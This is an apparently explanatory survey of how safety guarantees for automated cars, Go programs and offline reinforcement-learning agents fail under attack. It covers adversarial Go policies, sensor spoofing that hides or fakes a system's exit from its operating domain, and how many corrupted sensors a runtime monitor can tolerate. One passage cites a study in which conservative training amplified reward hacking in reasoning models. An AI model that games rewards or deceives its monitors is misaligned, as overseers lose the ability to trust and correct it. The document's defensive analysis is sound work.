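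Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first adds positions from known attacks to the training games, as KataGo's developer had done since December 2022. The second alternates for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender to beat it. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. The table shows how often newly trained cyclic attackers won, including one result from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 network.

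| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known attacks in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every retrained defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. In the nine-round contest, each new defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the latest attacker. But the next attacker could beat it with a slightly different ring, one with other stones inside it or in a new position on the board. These differences hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. This attack beat KataGo's December 2023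 network in 91 per cent of games when the network searched 512 positions per move.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final defender's training compute, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but 4 per cent at 4,096. The cyclic attacker against the December 2023 network won 65 per cent at 4,096 positions and 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. A threat model that caps the attacker's computing power could therefore support a limited claim, such as that no attacker within the cap can beat this defender more than one time in ten. Trying several attacks doesn't prove the claim, because another attack may need less computing power.

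By September 2026 the developers of KataGo were training transformer networks. The results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that this change alone won't remove the weakness, although they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, which would require ways to find attacks with less computing power. In their nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

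### People who count on the car to stop

Most people who exploit a cautious automated car mean no harm. Adam Millard-Ball, a planning scholar, analysed this behaviour in 2018 as a game of chicken at a crosswalk. The pedestrian and the car each do best by going first, and both do badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians often wait for human drivers because a driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive, but they don't have that reason to wait for an automated car that always yields.

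Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once at 1 and being hit at −10,000. She gains by stepping out if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. She waits for a human driver who fails to stop one time in a hundred, but not for a car that fails one time in a million. The better the car's guarantee, the more reason she has to behave in ways that the engineers assumed were rare. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity, which might make city streets more pleasant for walking but would slow the cars in cities and so make them less attractive to buy.

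Drivers have the same incentive. "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round," a British participant in a 2016 study said of automated cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars*. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles, citing a survey that Peng Liu and colleagues published in 2020. Overall, the 998 drivers surveyed in China and South Korea reported a stronger intention to bully machine drivers than human ones. In a later talk, Liu (2022) set out two hypotheses, that people apply the manners they use with each other to machines without thinking, or that they remember a machine isn't a person and treat it differently. The survey results fit the second hypothesis.

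But the survey measured what drivers said they would do and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show that aggression grows as people get used to the cars. Such growth would undermine a test of a million miles. There is less evidence of how people actually behave. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes road users harassing cars in field studies where a hidden driver made the car look driverless. In another study with a hidden driver, pedestrians took about as long to decide whether to cross in front of an apparently automated car as in front of an ordinary one.

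Goodall (2021) reports that in 73 per cent of the crashes that automated cars in California had in autonomous mode, another vehicle struck them from behind, whereas rear-end collisions make up about a third of all crashes. This difference could arise without bullying. Following drivers may misjudge cars that brake cautiously, or the automated cars may rarely cause other kinds of crash, which would make rear-end collisions a larger share of their total. *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) examines whether communication between vehicles would reduce drivers' intention to bully at junctions without signals.

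### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of formal driving rules that rely on reasonable behaviour by others. A car that follows them should never cause a collision, and if everyone follows them there should be none. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

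d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes the car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

At 20 metres a second for both vehicles, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 43 metres. On a busy road other drivers will move into such a gap, and the car must then fall back to restore it. If four drivers do this every minute and each sets the car back 25 metres, the rule still prevents collisions, but the car covers 1,100 metres a minute instead of 1,200.

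A fraudster after insurance money might deliberately swerve in 5 metres ahead of the car and brake hard, and a car with these reaction times and brakes would hit them. Under RSS the fraudster is responsible for the collision, so the claim that the car never causes one remains true. As with A ⇒ G, the car meets its specification because the assumption is broken, this time by the fraudster instead of the car. Passengers who want to know how likely they are to be hurt need a different guarantee.

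### What each defence costs

Engineers can widen the guarantee's domain to include the attack. For example, they could make the cars ignore a cone on the bonnet, but then a firefighter could not use one to hold a car in place, and activists could put the cone in front of the wheels instead. The Go results suggest that an attacker will often find a variant that the wider domain still excludes.

Designers can also assume the worst case. In the RSS example, assuming that the vehicle in front could stop instantly raises the following distance from 43 to 68 metres, which leaves even more room for others to cut in. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers may be able to prove claims about sensors that hold in every possible world, but not such claims about social behaviour. Control engineers have a less extreme method, covered later, that treats the disturbance as an opponent with limited strength.

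Limiting access makes attacks harder to prepare. Without KataGo's network to practise on, Wang and colleagues could not have trained their adversary as they did. But the finished adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games without having trained against them, and people have used the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, whose code isn't public. Volvo said in 2016 that it planned to leave its first automated cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't take advantage of them. Lenders use the same kind of secrecy against applicants who game a rule, but Volvo's would fail once people learned to recognise the cars by how they drive. Fences would keep pedestrians and activists away more reliably, but the cars could then drive only on fenced roads.

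Another option, which Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go, is to keep updating the system while attackers are still learning. But updating a car changes its policy, so engineers would have to show again that it meets its specification.

The car's last resort is to stop, which is what the activists with the cones wanted. The specification could forbid stopping in junctions or in front of fire stations, but a crowd can keep a car from moving away. The operator would need enough staff nearby to quickly clear as many cars as an attacker could stop at once. Past breakdowns are a poor guide to that number. If independent faults stop each car on one trip in a thousand, they will practically never stop ten cars on the same street at once, but ten people with cones could do it in a few minutes.

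## Can a system tell that it has left its operating domain, and can that check be deceived?

The activists' cones changed the street, and the cars' sensors detected them correctly. An attacker can also change what a car measures without changing the street. False measurements matter most for a runtime monitor, which has to notice when a guarantee's assumptions fail. A car certified for dry roads may drive onto ice at full speed if it has no monitor. A monitor can let it slow down in time, but only if the monitor's readings are right.

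### Assumptions that a machine can check

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first appeared in 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask designers to find assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. If a human operator is involved, the assumptions should also be easy to explain, so that the system can tell the operator why its guarantee may not hold. The weakest sufficient assumptions are ideal because the guarantee then covers the most situations, but they may be hard to check, so engineers may have to settle for stronger ones.

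For the car, the weakest assumption is roughly that the road ahead grips well enough for it to stop in the space available. The car can't measure that grip in advance, but it can easily measure the air temperature, so the engineers might assume instead that the air is above 4 degrees. Suppose 30 trips in 100 are colder than this, and the road is icy on 2 of those 30. The monitor then raises 30 alarms, and at least 28 of them are unnecessary.

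Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, work out when an alarm is worth acting on. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions, for example that A₁ and A₂ together guarantee safety.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on recorded runs, so that assumptions rated at 90 per cent hold about 90 per cent of the time.
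3. They combine the estimates, for instance by multiplying them. Two assumptions at 90 per cent each give 81 per cent.

A real run can fall outside the verified conditions in two ways. Either the model can't produce such a run at all, or it can do so only when the assumptions fail. Let e₁ be the largest share of the first group that may still turn out safe, and e₂ the largest share of the second. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

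P(the run is safe, given that the assumptions fail) ≤ e₁ + e₂

This bound limits the rate of false alarms but does not limit danger. If e₁ + e₂ is 0.2, at least four in five runs that break the assumptions end badly, so a monitor that correctly detects a broken assumption gives a useful warning. For the thermometer, e₁ + e₂ must be at least 0.93, so the bound is almost uninformative. The theorem therefore gives engineers a reason not to choose assumptions only because they are easy to check.

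Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that must climb a hill within a time limit and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When the assumptions failed, 18 per cent of the car's runs and 6 per cent of the underwater vehicle's were still safe. The product of the two monitors' estimates was higher for a safe case than for an unsafe one 78 per cent of the time for the car and 82 per cent for the underwater vehicle. For the better single monitor, the figures were 70 and 80 per cent. At its worst, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests.

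The theory is stronger for overconfidence, the dangerous kind of error. If the assumptions guarantee safety, a monitor that overstates the chance that they hold by at most e also overstates the chance of safety by at most e, whatever e₁ and e₂ are. But this requires a limit on the monitor's error, and the engineers estimate that error from runs in which nobody tampers with the readings.

### Monitors that err on the side of caution

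A monitor often can't observe the condition it is checking, so it has to infer that condition from noisy readings. A standard tool for this is a hidden Markov model, which describes a situation that changes at random from step to step and gives the probability of each reading in each situation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn such models from simulated runs, with each probability of a change given as an interval instead of a single number. The interval is wide where the data are sparse. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows.

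Suppose the car has a friction sensor that reads "slippery" on 80 per cent of icy roads and 5 per cent of others. The engineers can tell from a few winters' records only that between 1 and 10 per cent of roads are icy on a given night. The table compares their monitor with one that uses a single estimate of 4 per cent.

| Sensor reading | Chance of ice, single estimate | Chance of ice, interval | Interval monitor reports |
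|---|---|---|---|
| "Slippery" | 40% | 14% to 64% | 64% |
| "Normal" | 0.9% | 0.2% to 2.3% | 2.3% |

If the car is set to pull over when the chance of ice exceeds 50 per cent, only the interval monitor makes it do so after a "slippery" reading. Pulling over is right when the true share of icy roads is 8 per cent, because the chance of ice after that reading is then 58 per cent.

In one of Skurka and colleagues' benchmarks, where one robot tracks another, ordinary Markov monitors underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, while interval monitors almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest in rare situations, where an ordinary model may be badly wrong because it relies on a handful of examples. The interval method assumes that engineers know which situations can occur and which can follow which. When Skurka and colleagues left out some variables, even the interval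 monitor underestimated the risk in some runs of a simple board game. On the largest benchmarks, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones.

### Hidden exits and faked exits

The intervals in the example allow for ignorance about how often roads freeze, but not for an attacker who makes the friction sensor read "normal" on an icy road. The monitor then reports a risk of at most 2.3 per cent, but if the attacker strikes only on icy nights, the true risk is 100 per cent. Intervals wide enough to allow for any false reading would make the car treat every road as icy.

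An attacker can hide the car's exit from its operating domain by making the sensor read "normal" on ice, so the car continues as though its guarantee applied. An attacker can also fake an exit by making the sensor read "slippery" on a dry road, which causes the car to slow down or stop unnecessarily. The cone on the bonnet had much the same effect as a faked exit, without any interference with a sensor.

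The same choice exists for monitors that predict the consequences of an action instead of checking a list of conditions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on robots and vehicles that use learned world models in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. If a false reading corrupts the model's estimate of the current state, its prediction can make an unsafe action look certified, which they call a "predictive safety illusion".

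### False positions in the air

Aircraft encounter both kinds of deception. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming blocks them, and the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that the receiver accepts.

*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes crews who hear the order "Pull up!" while flying at a safe height, because the ground-proximity warning system is using a false position. Pilots sometimes have to silence the alarm during these faked exits. Ron Hay, who heads the international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that he feared pilots would stop trusting their safety systems. A crew that has silenced the alarm gets no warning when the ground really is close, so a faked exit can cause a real one to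 go unnoticed.

False signals can also shift an aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles, which can hide an exit from the operating domain. In September 2023, according to the flight-crew association OPSGROUP, a business jet bound for Dubai strayed about 80 nautical miles off its route after its navigation failed, and nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

The official figures count all kinds of interference, so they don't show how many crews received a false position. The Baltic region's governments told the International Civil Aviation Organisation that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April it affected 27.4 per cent of the region's flights. In June 2026, BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā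 līmenī* reported that interference over Latvia was still high, with hundreds of cases.

Benoit Figuet, whose website GPSWise tracks such incidents, told Hunt that interference affects about 900 flights a day. The governments' figure is about 1,000 a day around the Baltic alone, so either the two counts use different definitions or interference there has fallen. Counts also vary by source. When interference hit aircraft over the Netherlands in November 2026, GPSWise recorded around fifty, while air traffic control confirmed reports from seven on their way to Schiphol, according to ioplus' *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Controllers thought jamming was the likely cause. The crews knew they had lost the signal, switched to other systems and landed safely. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 post by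 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says the Federal Aviation Administration has more to do to prevent such attacks.

### Centrifuges, lidars and road signs

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack that hid a system's exit from its operating domain. It targeted the Siemens controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and made the centrifuges run far outside their normal limits while the operators' screens showed normal values. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. According to the control-security specialist Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings and replayed them during the attack. The plant really produced those readings, so a monitor that only checks whether each reading is within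 its limits will accept them.

Researchers have deceived car sensors in experiments. A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, and an attacker can shine other laser light into it. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, originally so that lidars on different cars would not interfere with each other. Whether this helps against such attacks depends on the attacker's goal.

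*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that adds false points to lidar data so that a vehicle misjudges its position. Its evaluation suggests that such attacks need countermeasures in any surroundings, and that randomising the lidar's timing is an effective defence. Randomised timing does not stop an attacker from drowning out real reflections, however. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that no existing protection prevents serious consequences such as failing to detect pedestrians.

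*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a newer prototype chip that does better. It recognises its own pulses by a kind of fingerprint and rejects others. During an attack on a lidar aimed at a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73 per cent of measurements were correct with this check. Without it, none were correct and the pedestrian disappeared from the picture. The researchers tested one attack on one scene and applied the check afterwards to recorded data, so the result doesn't show how well a car could use it while driving.

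Software can misread a scene that a camera has recorded accurately. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was a research model, not one from a commercial car. Because speed-limit signs are common, a monitor that checked only the classifier's output would have nothing unusual to flag.

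### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

The obvious remedy is to install more sensors and compare them. Suppose the car is on an icy road with a true friction of 0.1 and has three friction sensors, each exact unless corrupted. An attacker makes the corrupted sensors read 0.7, as on a dry road, and the car uses the median of the three readings.

| Corrupted sensors | Readings | Median | Do the sensors disagree? |
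|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | No |

The median gives the right answer with one corrupted sensor but not with two that agree. No other formula can fix this. The readings 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 can also come from a dry road with one corrupted sensor, so any rule that is right for one road is wrong for the other.

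Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove a general version of this for linear systems without noise. The state x of the system, such as its position and speed, changes as x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors read y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e(t) is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker controls the same q sensors throughout and can add any amount to them. The engineers know A and C but not which sensors are corrupted. They can always work out the state from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every non-zero vector z,

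the number of sensors that respond to z in at least one of the T rounds > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states. The condition means that the engineers could still work out the state after removing any 2q sensors. With three sensors that each measure friction, the condition holds for q = 1 but fails for q = 2, which would need five sensors.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example of the icy and dry roads. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors, which are split into two groups of q. An attacker who controls the first group in one state can produce exactly the same readings as an attacker who controls the second group in the other state.

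The number of sensors can therefore be misleading. Suppose a car has two satellite receivers and three wheel-speed sensors, and does not know where it started. Only the receivers' readings differ between two positions a mile apart, so 2 must be greater than 2q, and the car can't tolerate even one corrupted receiver. If the receivers disagree, the wheel-speed sensors can measure how far the car has gone but not which receiver is right.

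Fawzi and colleagues also show that if a controller can stabilise a system from its sensor readings despite an attack, those readings are also enough to work out the system's state.

A monitor may not need to know the state, however, because a warning that something is wrong can be enough to slow the car. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) defines a system's security index δ as the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to go undetected. Engineers can detect any smaller attack, and can correct any attack on fewer than δ/2 sensors. With seven sensors and an index of 5, an attacker may need to corrupt only three to make the correct state uncertain, but at least five to escape notice. The three friction sensors have an index of 3, so corrupting two is enough to mislead the median but not to hide the disagreement between sensors.

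Acting on every disagreement between sensors makes it easier to fake an exit from the operating domain. Suppose a car slows down when at least k of its three sensors read "slippery". If the road is dry and the sensors otherwise read correctly, an attacker must fool k of them to make the car slow down. Acting on every disagreement means setting k = 1, so fooling one sensor is enough.

| Car slows down if | Sensors an attacker needs to hide ice | Sensors an attacker needs to fake ice |
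|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reads "slippery" | 3 | 1 |
| Two read "slippery" (the median) | 2 | 2 |
| All three read "slippery" | 1 | 3 |

With N sensors, the two numbers always add to N + 1, so engineers can make an exit harder to hide only by making one easier to fake or by adding sensors. For a car that can safely slow down, the first row is probably the right choice, although people might then switch the monitor off, as pilots did with the terrain alarm.

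Detection is less reliable in practice than in the theorem because real sensors are noisy, so the monitor has to tolerate small disagreements. An attacker who keeps the false readings within that tolerance goes undetected.

### What has to be trusted instead

Counting corrupted sensors makes sense only if corrupting one doesn't corrupt the others. Two satellite receivers that pick up the same false signal count as two corrupted sensors but take no more effort to attack than one. Sensors that use different physical principles are harder to deceive together. An aircraft can compare its satellite position with ground-based radio beacons, radar, and an inertial system, which adds up the aircraft's accelerations and needs no outside signal. But connecting the systems can remove this independence. Hunt reports that satellite signals also feed aircraft clocks and weather radar, so a false signal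 can affect several instruments that seem separate.

Authentication checks that a signal comes from the right source. The lidar prototype authenticates its own pulses, and since July 2025 Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a service that lets civilian receivers check that navigation messages are genuine. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and a genuine message can still pass the check if someone records it and resends it later. Authentication probably wouldn't have stopped Stuxnet either, because the false readings came from the plant's own controllers.

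Engineers can also check readings against how the machine can move. If a car's reported position jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second, the reading is wrong. *D-SLAMSpoof* includes a defence that suppresses such sudden errors. Slow errors are harder to catch. An airliner's inertial system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so it can't expose a false satellite position that moves away from the true one more slowly than that.

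A monitor can go further and rely only on how the system moves. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates its position from the images, and a controller steers using the estimates. They leave out the camera and the network, and calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Since the true position isn't available during taxiing, one version of their monitor uses the estimates alone. It accepts a sequence only if every true path consistent with it stays on the taxiway.

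This monitor's guarantee doesn't require the estimates to be correct, so it still holds when the camera is deceived. It relies on the starting position, the controller and the model of how the aircraft moves. However, the monitor rejects more sequences than one with access to the true position. If wind or a slippery surface can push the aircraft sideways by an unknown amount, the range of possible positions grows with every metre, and the monitor would eventually have to stop the aircraft.

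If a monitor slows the car whenever any of its three friction sensors reads "slippery", the safety guarantee no longer depends on the road being dry. It depends instead on no attacker controlling all three sensors and on the warning coming early enough for the car to slow down. Engineers can make it harder to control all three, for instance by mounting the sensors in different places and using a different measuring principle for each. But the monitor can't check whether all three are corrupted, because three readings of "normal" look the same whether none of the sensors is corrupted or all of them are. Evidence that they are not all corrupted has to come from outside the car, such as an estimate of how hard it would be to corrupt all three.

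## Does planning with a penalty for uncertainty keep an agent where its model is valid?

A monitor reacts when a car is already leaving its operating domain. Developers can also try to make the car prefer plans that stay inside the domain, by lowering the score of any plan whose outcome its world model can't predict well. This idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from recordings alone because trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The situations and actions that the recordings cover are called the support of the data, and outside it the model can only extrapolate.

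### Why the best-looking plan is often wrong

Suppose a planner compares 100 routes that are all really worth 5. It has plenty of recordings of 90 of them, and the model's estimates for these have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. It has few recordings of the other ten, and the errors for these have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest estimate is about 5.5 among the 90 routes and about 9.6 among the ten. The planner will choose one of the ten more than 99 per cent of the time, and the estimated value of its chosen route will average almost twice the real value.

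The model's errors here are as often too low as too high, but a planner that takes the highest estimate usually picks a route the model has overestimated. Comparing more routes makes this worse. If the planner compared 1,000 poorly known routes instead of ten, the best-looking one would score about 14.7.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* describes how this could cause an accident. A robot approaches a hidden obstacle, and its internal state no longer tracks the obstacle's position. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

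Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed the effect in *MOReL*, with simulated robots that learned to run and hop from recordings. A planner with no protection against model errors did about as well as earlier methods at first, but after it had spent a few hundred rounds improving inside the learned model, its performance on the actual task often fell quickly.

### Subtracting a penalty

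Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, change the reward that the planner maximises:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalized. The planner searches for the policy with the highest total r̃ in the learned model.

Suppose the car can take a main road it has often driven or a shortcut it has few recordings of. The table shows the sum of u over each route.

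| Route | Worth according to the model | Estimated error u | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 7 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With λ = 2 the car takes the main road, and with λ = 0.5 it takes the shortcut. The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.86.

### What the lower bound requires

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised score is a lower bound on its true return, under a condition on u. The argument has three steps:

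1. The model misjudges a policy's return because, at each step, it misjudges how much the next state is worth. The total error is the discounted sum of these misjudgements.
2. Each misjudgement is at most c · d, where c is the largest total reward that the system could still collect and d is the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state.
3. If u is at least as large as d for every state and action, subtracting λu with λ = γc removes at least as much as the model can have added. (γ is again the discount factor.)

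If the condition holds in the example with λ = 2, the main road's true value is between 6 and 8, and the shortcut's is between 2 and 18. The planner chooses the route with the higher guaranteed minimum, so it may miss a shortcut worth 18.

The proof requires a very large λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities then incurs a penalty of 0.99, about as much as the best possible reward for a step, so a planner would avoid almost anything it couldn't predict nearly perfectly. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ.

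They also replace u with an estimate. They train several neural networks on the same data, each of which predicts the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and use the largest standard deviation as u. They say this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", so the lower bound applies to an idealised version of MOPO and not to the program they tested.

A larger λ compensates for estimates that are too small by the same factor everywhere, but no λ helps if they are too small in only one place. Suppose the networks estimate u for the shortcut as 0.5, although the true error is 4. The shortcut then scores 3 points more than the main road whatever λ is. This can happen when all the networks learn the same mistake. For example, if every recording comes from a human driver, every network will learn that pedestrians usually wait at the kerb, and all of them will have low uncertainty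 about it.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem inaccurate uncertainty estimates are. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that estimated uncertainty is typically highly correlated with prediction error outside the data, but that inaccurate estimates often make the resulting policies worse. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the estimates may not match the true dynamics where data are scarce, though it cites studies in which groups of networks estimated uncertainty more accurately than the alternatives. A high correlation is enough to improve average performance, but the lower bound holds only if u is large enough everywhere. Conformal methods can give error bounds that hold with a chosen probability if new data resemble the old.

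### A state with no way out

Kidambi and colleagues use a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. They call a state-action pair "known" if they can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities are within a distance α of the true ones. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent never leaves and where it gets a large negative reward at every step. A planner using this pessimistic model therefore learns to avoid unknown pairs.

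A policy's true return can be lower than its return in the pessimistic model by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors about where the system starts. Here R is the largest reward in a step and α is the largest error in the model's probabilities within the known territory. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800 · α, while the total reward must lie between −100 and 100. An α of 1 per cent allows a gap of 198, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee a gap below 1, the model's probabilities would have to be right to within about 1 in 20,000 throughout the known territory.

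The agent also loses any gains it could have made in unknown territory. If the best policy first enters that territory at step 500, the loss from staying out is at most 1.3, but if it enters at step 100, the loss can reach 73. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better.

Like MOPO, the practical version of MOReL relies on an estimate. It trains four networks and treats a state and action as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold that the developers choose.

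*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction, but its final state gives a reward of 0. This discourages the agent only if it would otherwise have received a positive reward. If the agent loses a point for every minute of driving, ending the trip with a reward of 0 is better than continuing, so the planner has a reason to enter unknown states.

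### Scores on simulated robots

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a set of recordings of simulated robots, where a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Over twelve sets of recordings, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO, against 4 for a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not account for the missing data. Later methods have outperformed both. On a newer version of the recordings, results from a 2024 comparison imply averages of 70 for MOPO and 80 for a later penalty method called MOBILE.

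These scores measure reward, and a robot can earn a high reward outside the support of its data. Yu and colleagues built two tests in which a high reward required leaving the data. In one, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the researchers then rewarded it for jumping. MOPO earned about 4,000 points, while the best recorded run was worth about 1,800. Yu and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted an agent that leaves its data when the expected gain outweighs the risk, but someone who relies on a guarantee for the recorded conditions wants the agent to stay within them.

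### When a perfect model made things worse

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. A perfect model has no error to penalise, so u is 0 everywhere and all the penalty methods become identical. If model errors were the only problem, the resulting method should have scored at least as well as before. Instead, its score fell by more than 80 per cent on five of nine sets of recordings. The table shows three of the nine, each recorded from a partly trained robot.

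| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The problem arises because these methods simulate only short runs of, say, ten steps, each starting from a recorded state, to keep errors from accumulating. Some states can be reached only on the last step. The program uses its estimate of such a state's value to evaluate the step before, but it never tries an action from that state, so nothing corrects a bad estimate. The policy then steers towards the states whose values are most overestimated. In a simple test environment, Sims and colleagues fixed the problem by correcting the estimates at just 0.4 per cent of the states.

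They infer that the penalties had mostly worked by accident. States that the program can barely reach tend to be far from the recordings, where u is high, so a penalty on model error also discourages the program from going there. Their method, RAVL, keeps several estimates of each state's worth and uses the lowest, without needing to estimate the model's error.

Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere, and that the two remedies can be combined. The proofs for MOPO and MOReL also still hold, since they assume a planner that finds the best policy over full-length runs. But the benchmark scores are now weak evidence that a penalty protects an agent from a wrong model. Developers who improve a car's model would need to test its planner again, because a smaller penalty may expose a fault that the larger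 one had masked.

### Learning without the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They treat each network in the group as a possible world and train an agent with a memory to do well on average across them, so that it can work out in use which world it is in. The agent trains on imagined runs of 64 to 512 steps, which stop early if uncertainty gets too high. On 33 sets of recordings, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

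They illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty plays the first machine forever, while Ni and colleagues' agent tries the second and then keeps to the better one. Suppose it spends the first ten of 100 plays on the second machine. Its average payout falls from 0.5 to 0.47 if that machine pays out 20 per cent of the time, and rises to 0.8 if it pays out 80 per cent of the time.

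Trying the unknown machine is worthwhile because a bad result does little harm, but the same approach would be unwise for a car that has never driven on ice, since its first attempt could end in an accident. The benchmark averages do not distinguish between these cases.

Caution learned in training may also not last if a system keeps learning in use. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. It reports that more conservative offline training, which keeps a model closer to a reference policy, can amplify reward hacking when the model later adapts online. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Developers usually assume that more conservative training makes a model's later behaviour safer.

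### An agent that asks before doing something new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger result for an idealised agent. The agent starts with a probability for each of many possible world models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. Developers set a number β between 0 and 1. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

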